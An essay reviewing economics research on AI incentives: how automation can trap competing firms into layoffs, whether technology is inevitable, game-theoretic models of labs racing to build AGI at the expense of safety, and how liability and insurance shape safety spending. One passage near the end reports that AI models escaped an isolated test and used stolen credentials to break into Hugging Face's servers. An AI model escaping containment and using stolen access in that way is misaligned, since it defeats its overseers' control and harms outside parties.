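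A firm that replaces a well-paid worker with a machine may harm that worker. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how the firm can also harm other firms, because workers are customers too.

In a hypothetical industry of twenty identical firms, each worker earns 100 and spends half of their income on the industry's products. AI can do a worker's job for 70, so a firm that replaces one worker saves 30. The worker makes up 20 of the lost 100 from other income, so their income falls by 80 and they spend 40 less on the industry's products. The firms still produce as much as before, so the 40 in lost sales reduces their combined profit by the same amount. This loss is spread evenly over all twenty firms, so the firm that replaced the worker bears only 2 of it.

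That firm therefore gains 30 − 2 = 28. The other nineteen firms lose 2 each, or 38 in total. The industry as a whole loses 10, and the worker loses 80.

If all twenty firms do the same, each saves 30 on its own worker but loses 2 for every worker replaced, or 40 in total, so each ends up 10 worse off than if none had done so. A firm that holds back alone does worse still, because it loses 38 from the others' layoffs and saves nothing. Whatever the others do, each firm is 28 better off if it replaces its worker. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice leads to a result that all of them would like to avoid. The firms in the example end up there even though each knows exactly what will happen.

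In general, if s is the saving from automating a job, ℓ the sales that the industry loses and N the number of firms, a firm automates when s is greater than ℓ ÷ N, but the industry gains only when s is greater than ℓ. The profit motive therefore does damage here only in combination with competition. A single company that owned the whole industry would bear the full loss of 40 and keep its workers, even if its owners cared only about money. With two firms, each bears 20 and both automate.

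The example also shows how the trap could mislead AI developers. A firm would pay up to 98 to replace a worker, because at that price its savings would still cover the 2 it loses in sales. The industry gains only if the AI costs less than 60. Between 60 and 98, developers can sell a product that leaves its buyers worse off as a group. If rewards direct invention, as the studies of medicines and machinery suggest, this market will attract inventors too.

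Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation fixes the problem completely. In the example, the right tax is 38 per automated job, which equals the loss the firm causes the others. A firm that automated a job would then lose 10, the same as the industry as a whole, so it would keep the worker. A tax on profits wouldn't prevent automation, because a firm that keeps, say, 70% of its profit would still earn more by automating. A voluntary agreement would fail too, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

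In the full model, unlike the example, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so firms usually automate only some of them. With one plausible set of numbers and many competing firms, they automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

The result depends heavily on what happens to the workers. If they soon move to better-paid jobs, they spend more than before, the firms share the benefit, and each firm automates too *little*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this possible but point out that people who lost their jobs in past waves of layoffs typically suffered large, lasting pay cuts.

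A more basic objection is that the model measures money rather than goods. In its simplest version, the firms produce just as much after the layoffs as before, and the price falls because the workers have less to spend. Anyone whose income hasn't fallen can therefore buy the same products for less. The industry's owners do lose 10, but some of that is a gain for customers outside the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this point when they extend the model to AI that produces more than a person would. They also assume at first that owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products, but that matters less here, because even spending all 30 they saved wouldn't replace the lost 40.

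If the trap were already operating on a large scale, mass layoffs would coincide with falling profits in industries with many competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to show this, and they describe their result as identifying a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis.

### Would it have happened anyway?

All of this assumes that different rewards would have led to different technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny this in *The future of AI is already written*. Their argument deserves an answer even though they work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job there.

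Barnett and colleagues infer from the history of invention that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whoever is around to invent them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain independently built jet engines in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and his rival Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers, in a civilisation that had developed separately from theirs for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, first became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

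Societies sometimes reject a technology. Barnett and colleagues argue that this works when a good substitute exists, as coal and gas did for nuclear power, but not when the technology offers a large and unique advantage, as nuclear weapons did. They put AI that can do whole jobs in the second group. A better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to operate it, so the number of cleaners limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. With robots that need no cleaner, a company can clean a thousand rooms at once by building a thousand robots. Barnett and colleagues argue that firms that automate fully will, over time, outcompete firms that only assist their staff, and that a developer who refuses on principle to build such systems therefore changes only who builds them.

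The point about robots is hard to rebut in the long run, because once a machine alone can do a job as well as a person using one, the person's wage is an extra cost. The history is less persuasive. Hall and Héroult show that neither inventor was essential, but both could expect to profit from cheap aluminium, so their example is little evidence of what they would have done under a different reward. In the machinery study, firms that faced different rewards invented different things.

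Barnett and colleagues accept that profit matters. They argue that physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" fix the future. They agree with the critics that incentives drive automation, but disagree about whether anybody can change those incentives. Germany changed them with a labour reform, and a government could also change them by taxing software and wages equally.

They also concede that it may be possible to delay or regulate a technology, though not to give it up entirely. This concession matters more than they seem to think, because a delay can turn an industry's loss from automation into a gain. If the same AI reached the twenty firms in the earlier example ten years later, when retraining had improved, a worker who lost a job could replace 60 of the lost 100 instead of 20. The worker would then spend 20 less on the industry's products instead of 40 less. The saving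 would still be 30, so the industry would gain 10 from automation instead of losing 10.

The form a technology takes and its safeguards can vary just as much. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a phone assistant for cleaners with disabilities, which explains tasks and checks the results, with Amazon's app for its delivery drivers, which hires, monitors and dismisses them. They guess that the two use much the same technology. Even nuclear weapons, Barnett and colleagues' best example, exist in only nine countries, and treaties have limited their testing and who may acquire them.

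Drago goes further in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so he also has a commercial interest in his argument. His best historical example is the wheel, which people in ancient Mexico put on toys but not on carts, although they built fine roads and moved heavy loads on foot. The eventual arrival of carts in Mexico is a weak objection, because the theory that every technology arrives eventually would fit any history.

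Drago's main precedent for AI is solar power. Solar power once cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments subsidised panels before they could compete, and the panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Tools that assist workers might improve in the same way if enough people bought them early. Many would want to, because people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them employable. Drago adds that this has to happen soon, since people who have already lost their incomes can't buy much.

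The comparison with solar power is flawed because electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, so the panel only had to become cheap. An assisted worker still needs a wage, however cheap the tool becomes, and so must keep contributing something that the machine can't provide alone. Drago admits that he cannot guarantee success. Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and make people rich, which is a reason to hurry it along even if it is coming anyway. This weakens another of Drago's arguments, that people who really thought automation inevitable wouldn't bother to recruit for it.

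### Tools that help workers also sell

Butterick's premise, that employers will pay more to remove a salary than to help the person who earns it, is not always true. Suppose a worker costs an employer $100 a day and makes goods that sell for $150. A machine that does the whole job is worth at most $100 a day to the employer, the wage it saves. A tool that doubles the worker's output is worth up to $150 a day, the extra sales it brings in, if customers will buy the extra goods at the same price.

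That condition matters because, if customers want no more than before, an employer with ten workers can give the tool to five of them and dismiss the rest. The tool still assists everyone who uses it, but it has eliminated half the jobs. Whether the more profitable product replaces workers therefore depends on the industry as well as the tool. There is a lot of unmet demand for medical care, for example, but much less for payroll processing.

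Assistance also has an advantage while AI still makes mistakes. A doctor can benefit from an adviser that is sometimes wrong, but a system that works alone has to be right almost every time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to keep people in most expert work for a long time, because they believe AGI is distant. The argument weakens as models become reliable enough to work unsupervised, and they are improving quickly. Barnett and colleagues agree that AI will mostly assist people, at least in the near term.

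Some such tools are already in use. Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, has one that helps engineers diagnose faults and reportedly halves the time they need to write a maintenance report. By June 2024 almost 80% of American patent examiners had used AI search to look for earlier inventions. A Chinese delivery platform built a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with impaired hearing. These couriers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues because they couldn't easily ring customers, and the gap disappeared once they had the chatbot. The platform had a commercial reason to build it, since the platform gets more deliveries and happier customers from the same couriers.

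Employers' announcements about layoffs suggest that AI is replacing workers, but they are weak evidence of cause. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that employers named AI as a main cause in over half of the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are disappointing, will sound better to its investors if it attributes layoffs to AI.

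Figures on how many people use AI don't show whether it is replacing workers either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that about 80% of American workers have jobs that include tasks a language model could affect, but this measures only what could happen. Schneider's engineers may spend the hours they save on harder repairs, or the company may employ fewer engineers. The software and the number of requests its users make could be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers would have to follow employers for several years after they adopt a tool and compare their output, staff and wages with those of similar employers that didn't adopt it.

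## How the prize for being first makes companies hurry

A company that has decided what to build still has to decide how quickly to build it. Testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing a powerful AI system, and the first to finish earns 100. Each can be careful or fast. A disaster would leave both firms with nothing. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one is fast, and 20% if both are. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, and firms that make the same choice are equally likely to finish first.

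A firm's expected payoff is the chance that there is no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100. A fast firm with a careful rival, for example, can expect 0.90 × 0.80 × 100 = 72. The other payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49 | 18 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 40 |

Each firm can expect to earn more by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and expect 40 each. If both had been careful, each could have expected 49, with a tenth of the risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in which twenty firms each replace a worker.

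Now suppose that a fast firm beats a careful one only 52% of the time. Against a careful rival, speed brings 0.90 × 52 = 46.8, which is less than the 49 that care brings. Against a fast rival, care brings 0.90 × 48 = 43.2, which is more than the 40 that speed brings. Both firms will now be careful, even though they still compete for the same prize.

The switch comes at around 55%, so in this example even a small advantage from speed is enough to start a race. Doubling the prize to 200 would not change the firms' choices, because all the payoffs would double too. The size of the prize matters only relative to whatever else the firms would lose in a disaster, and here they would lose nothing else.

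### More rivals and more information

The first formal model of a race to build AI came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*. Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, they all choose:

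s = μ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams, and μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If there are only two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, they take every precaution and there is no disaster.

A company can have the maximum enmity in this model, an e of 1, without hating anyone. It only has to consider losing the race as bad as a disaster, as would any firm that cares only about its own money and would earn nothing if a rival won. An investor with equal stakes in every team would have an e of 0 and no reason to want any of them to hurry.

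If the two teams in the example can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team then takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead, which is very little when the race is close.

More competitors usually make things worse in this model, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In that paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

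However, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, earlier found that competition between two firms can be the worst case. In that model, looser restrictions make a firm's technology stronger, and the risk to everyone depends only on the least restricted system. A firm that is stricter than its rivals therefore weakens itself without making anybody safer, so all the firms end up equally lax. But with many competitors, a slight loosening is less likely to decide who wins. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1) ÷ N², where N is the number of firms. This ratio is 0.25 for two firms and 0.16 for five.

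So it is hard to say in general whether merging several labs into two would make AI safer. In all the models, though, a single developer is more careful than two rivals.

### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, companies race to build AGI even though the winner should expect a net loss. Suppose that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 600, whoever builds it, and is otherwise worth 100 to the winner. The winner's expected payoff is 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 600 = −40. A losing firm's is −120, because it faces the same risk of disaster without any chance of the prize. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, each firm would rather be the one to do it. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate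 and hope to be the one that wins."

The race to be first is one possible explanation for why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. They can sincerely believe the warnings and still feel pressure to hurry. The race also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everybody lets each firm take more care without falling behind. A firm might be able to do this without regulation if it could convince its rivals that it was committed to a slower pace, because they would then slow down too.

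In this model, giving each firm more money or chips always brings AGI sooner but doesn't always make it more dangerous. When there are few firms, reaching AGI is worth something to them, and a firm with more resources can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Following that advice would be risky without knowing whether the industry is above the critical number, which depends on things nobody has measured, such as the chance of catastrophe.

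Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if a disaster would hurt winners and losers equally, the harm appears on both sides of each competitor's decision and cancels out. A bigger possible disaster then deters nobody and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which competitors deploy AGI even though they expect a net loss. Tan expects even a serious accident to change little, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

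The cancellation works only if a firm can't reduce the danger by holding back. In the game at the start of this section, a firm can, because the risk is 20% if both firms are fast but 10% if only one is. Suppose a disaster also cost each firm 300, on top of the lost prize. Against a careful rival, a firm could then expect 43 from being careful and 42 from being fast. Against a fast rival, it could expect −12 from being careful and −20 from being fast. Being careful is better in both cases, so the worse disaster would deter both firms from hurrying. Tan's conclusion applies best when one reckless developer is enough to create the whole danger.

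### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

The economist Li Gan tries to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three equal labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. A slower lab has done more safety research by the time it reaches each level of capability.

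When the three labs race, they spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Three forces determine how fast a racing lab goes. The first is discounting, since money is worth less the later it arrives. The second is the shared hazard. A lab's speed endangers all three labs, but the lab counts only its own third of the expected loss. The third is the contest for the commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

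Gan measures each force by how much a month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Discounting alone requires a 0.25% cut in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period. The shared hazard adds 0.50% and the contest to be first adds 7.5%, so a racing lab will wait a month only if doing so cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3%, which is 33 times what discounting alone requires.

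The share of the added risk that comes from the contest depends on which force is removed first. If the prize first stops depending on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. In that order, the contest accounts for only 39% of the added risk.

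The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including its better chance of winning. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the difference, removed first | 91% | 69% |
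| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, then, the contest explains most of the added risk in the more dangerous case and less than half in the other.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them as an illustration, not as measurements of real labs. Nobody has observed how strongly the prize depends on arriving first, either. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Discounting and the shared hazard could explain only a small part of that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest, and its large share is partly a result of Gan's assumption.

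The assumed discount rate of only 3% a year also increases the share attributed to the contest. If investors wanted 10%, discounting and the shared hazard would together account for 2.5 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the contest would account for 5.8 points, not 7.5. The model also assumes that labs ignore what they earn from customers along the way. Real labs need that income to pay for compute they have already ordered, which gives them a reason to hurry even if nobody wins a prize at the end.

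The model is more useful for showing what changes the labs' speed. With the fitted numbers, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would take 29 months and run a 49% risk. If it mattered twice as much, they would finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk.

Labs respond to better safety research by going faster, which offsets much of its benefit. In this model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute reduces the risk to 54% if the labs race, but to 4% if they follow a common rule. If only one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls only to 57%. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which companies promised safety controls but no speed limit, leaves the incentive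 to race unchanged in the model.

A more surprising result is that open source would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule without anybody ordering them to. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so the lab would have to take into account all the danger it added.

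Real releases are rarely so complete, because labs publish late and keep some research private. Either would restore part of the advantage. Gan also leaves out the fact that published research reaches foreign rivals. The catastrophe in the model is AI escaping control, so the result doesn't cover the harm that criminals might do with openly published AI models.

### When rivals can slow down together

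At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would race even if it knew its rivals would stop. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, they are in a different game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to hunt alone if the other won't.

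The essay compares the gain W from winning with the loss D from a disaster. If the other side holds back, building AGI alone is a bad bet when the chance of disaster is greater than:

W ÷ (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so the main problem is making sure that the other is keeping it.

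The essay's arithmetic is compatible with Tan's. In both, a side that is sure its rival will build AGI should build it too, because the disaster would come either way. But Tan starts from a race already under way, while the essay addresses whether the two sides could agree not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related point that one side's racing gives the other a reason to race.

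*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more detailed answer. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

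Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and that safety advances half as fast as the firms can. If two firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra half-year of progress every year. This raises each firm's profits by about 2.5% a year, after subtracting the harm from its rival's progress. If being ahead of safety brings a risk of disaster below 2.5% a year, neither firm will stick to the slower pace.

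If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it loses half a year of its own progress every year, worth about 5%. So once the risk is above 5% a year, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't, and two firms racing forever is no longer a stable outcome. When the risk is between 2.5% and 5%, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes. The firms would prefer the slower pace, but they can still get stuck in a race because each expects the other to keep racing.

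For a shared slowdown to last, rivals must also be able to see whether the others are slowing down. If firms can develop models in secret for months before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the others respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could reduce this advantage.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), also considers how much the firms trust each other. Each firm fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

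This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model the teams choose their safety level once, so a team can use what it knows about its rivals only to decide how much care to skip. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so a firm that lets its rival see it slow down gives the rival a reason to do the same. Publishing how capable a lab's models are could therefore be harmful unless other labs can react to restraint, in which case it could help.

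There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and earned them more right away. But each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

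Contrary to the researchers' predictions, players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people who disliked risk did not choose safety more often. Further analysis showed that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also took more risks when they were behind, although this effect was weaker and depended on the method of analysis.

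The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a shared danger. The volunteers also weren't running companies. But their responses to their opponents fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player should race whatever the other one does.

### What profit adds to the race

The prize in most of these models is a number that could stand for money, military power or fame. Armstrong and colleagues write about teams, Tan applies the argument to states as well as companies, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also describe competition between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival country.

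Polborn's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which had nothing to do with profit. In 1942 some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but they also feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance of catastrophe was more than about three in a million. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn thinks nobody could have known the risk so precisely.

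So a race alone isn't evidence that profit is driving it. But a commercial race differs from others in several ways that affect how people might slow it down.

One difference is how much the competitors can lose. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so a disaster that kills everybody is no worse for a company's accounts than one that bankrupts it. If a company could gain as much from winning as it could lose in a disaster, the essay's threshold is 50%. The people who run the company would also die in a disaster that killed everybody, so their threshold should be far lower if they count their own lives and their families'. The race is therefore more like a prisoner's dilemma when competitors are driven by profit than when they are driven by the wish to survive.

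Impatient investors can add to the hurry, because a shareholder who wants a quick return gives less weight to dangers that will grow over several years. Fudenberg and Koh find that patient firms are more likely to keep to a safe pace when the risk increases as their development gets further ahead of safety.

Money is much easier to share than glory or military supremacy. Suppose the winner in the original two-firm game had to give 45 of its 100 to the loser. A fast firm with a careful rival would expect about 48, less than the 49 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, a firm would expect about 42 if it was careful and 40 if it was fast. Both firms would therefore be careful, even though a fast firm would still beat a careful one 80% of the time. Tan proposes such an agreement, along with making companies pay for the harm they cause. Companies could get part of the same effect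 by owning shares in each other. Google, for example, has a stake in Anthropic, so it doesn't lose everything if Anthropic wins.

The value of being first also depends on the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several reasons why an early lead in AI might last. Users' requests and corrections provide data for improving the product. A company with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster. Customers who have built their work around one AI system, or have taught it their preferences, will find it hard to switch to another.

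In one model, two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. A large advantage from being first can make both release too early. This is more likely when the two firms' technologies are similar, because beating a rival to market is worth more if the rival's product would also have worked. But if release reveals whether a product is safe, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and both may move more slowly than would maximize their joint profits. The firms can withdraw an unsafe product in this model, so this reason to wait doesn't help with an AI system that nobody can switch off.

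The chatbot market suggests that an early lead is worth less than companies might think. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a public chatbot, yet Anthropic now has the higher revenue, and both have been cutting prices. If AGI is a similar product, arriving a few months late won't cost a company much, and companies are taking risks for an advantage that competitors will soon erode.

AGI might be different if it can do the research needed to improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then keep growing. Companies decide how much to hurry before they know which kind of market they are in. Investors who believe that one company will take nearly the whole market have reason to fund the fastest company.

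## Which harms a company pays for, and when safety pays

Safety work costs money even when no rival is close behind. Engineers have to test a model and fix the problems they find, and the compute they use could have served customers or trained the next model. Most risk management in AI is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so the amount of safety work a company does depends heavily on what it stands to gain.

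A company seeking profit will keep spending on safety until the last dollar saves it just a dollar of expected loss, which is the size of a loss times its probability. It counts only the losses that fall on itself. Suppose a lab's model has a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage, of which the lab itself could lose at most $1 billion. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then saves society $100 million a year in expected damage, but saves the lab only $10 million. The lab can lower the risk in steps:

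| Yearly risk | Cost of the step | Worth it for society? | Worth it for the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 3% | $2 million | Yes | Yes |
| 3% to 2% | $8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2% to 1% | $30 million | Yes | No |
| 1% to 0% | $200 million | No | No |

The lab spends $10 million and stops at a 2% risk. The next step would cost $30 million and spare society $100 million of expected damage, but it would save the lab only $10 million.

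This lab takes every safety measure that pays for itself, and it would also take the $30 million step if it stood to lose at least $3 billion in an accident. Whether the profit incentive produces enough safety depends on how much of the harm the company pays for, through lost customers, lawsuits or insurance premiums.

### Customers who can leave

Many AI failures annoy the people who pay for the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a lab would gain a large advantage over its competitors if it stopped its models from making things up. Safety research can also improve the product. Labs have worked hard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method makes a chatbot more useful as well as less likely to be offensive.

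Business buyers are especially wary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted deliberately slowing their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another survey, over 90% wanted insurance designed for the risks of advanced AI, though Trout, the lead author, works for a company that insures AI agents and could benefit from this second finding. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to protect business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Such a promise makes a supplier pay for its own model's mistakes, which gives it a reason to prevent them.

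Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, but few people know what its developer does with their data. Some users have developed delusions that a chatbot gradually reinforced, and a person in that state is unlikely to switch to a competitor. Companies that want to use AI throughout their business also struggle to judge a complex system that changes every few months.

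### Who pays for a chatbot's mistakes?

When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about refunds, the airline lost the resulting case. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models safety spending when one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, and those firms bear the cost of the model's mistakes.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, which damages an agency's reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much safety training to add, using its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

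cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents with only minimal safety training. The agency adds k training examples to the provider's n. The number β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's general examples are for the agency's particular work. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's own, but they help every agency.

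Competition gives the agencies an extra reason to invest in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. If two agencies offer very similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a safety improvement that raises their combined profit by $100 raises the profit of the agency that makes it by about $167 and lowers its rival's by $67. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximize their joint profit. Ignoring the harm to competitors leads to more safety here, whereas it made things worse in the earlier example of twenty firms replacing their workers.

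This may still be less safety than is best for everybody. If customers' gain from cheaper and better service also counts, two agencies always spend too little on safety. Three or more can spend too much if their services are similar enough. As more competitors enter the market, each agency also sells less and can save less by preventing accidents, so it aims for less safety.

In this model, the provider pays nothing for accidents, so it benefits from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer AI system. Suppose that ten agencies would each gain $3 million from safety training that costs the provider $20 million. The training is worthwhile, since the total gain is $30 million. But if the two sides have equal bargaining power, each agency gives up only half of its gain in a higher fee. The provider would get back only $15 million of its $20 million, so it doesn't do the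 training. The agencies would be better off if each contributed $2 million in advance, but each bargains separately, after the provider has decided what to spend.

The shortfall can be large. In the simplest case, the provider charges a flat subscription and the agencies always add some training of their own. Compared with the amount that would maximize the industry's profit, the provider then uses this fraction of training examples:

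φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

where φ is the provider's share of the gain. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider uses only a quarter of the best number. Charging by use, as Anthropic does for most of its revenue, makes the shortfall worse. A fee on every use raises an agency's costs relative to its competitors', so the agency resists it more strongly and the provider ends up with a smaller share.

The provider may sometimes invest more in safety than is best for the industry. This can happen when it does so much safety training that the agencies add none, because competition between the agencies can then raise the fees they will pay. In this model, a legal minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, but a very strict one could make firms give up on AI or drive the provider out of business.

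Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The accidents in the model are small mistakes that become steadily rarer with more training, and the firm whose chatbot makes them bears the cost. The results give some reason for optimism about bad advice and offensive answers, but not about accidents that hurt people who never used the product.

### Victims who were never customers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). Hugging Face couldn't have avoided this by choosing a different chatbot, and outsiders like it depend mainly on the law for protection. If courts made companies pay for all the harm they do, the lab in the first example would gain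 $100 million from the $30 million step, and would take it.

Courts make companies pay for only some of the harm they cause. Victims must show who caused their loss, and Trout thinks they would probably fail if many interacting AI agents caused the harm. A million people who each lose $20 are unlikely to sue unless a lawyer can combine their claims.

A company that loses in court can't pay more than it has. Trout asked in 2025 whether AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most that insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but Trout thought the bill might bankrupt start-ups such as Anthropic. Anthropic could now pay it, since it had more than seven times that amount available even before its share sale.

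For the richest labs, bankruptcy now limits liability only in much larger disasters, but those worry people like Lovely most. If Anthropic caused $15 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose the company's whole value of $1.5 trillion, which is a tenth of the harm, as in the first example.

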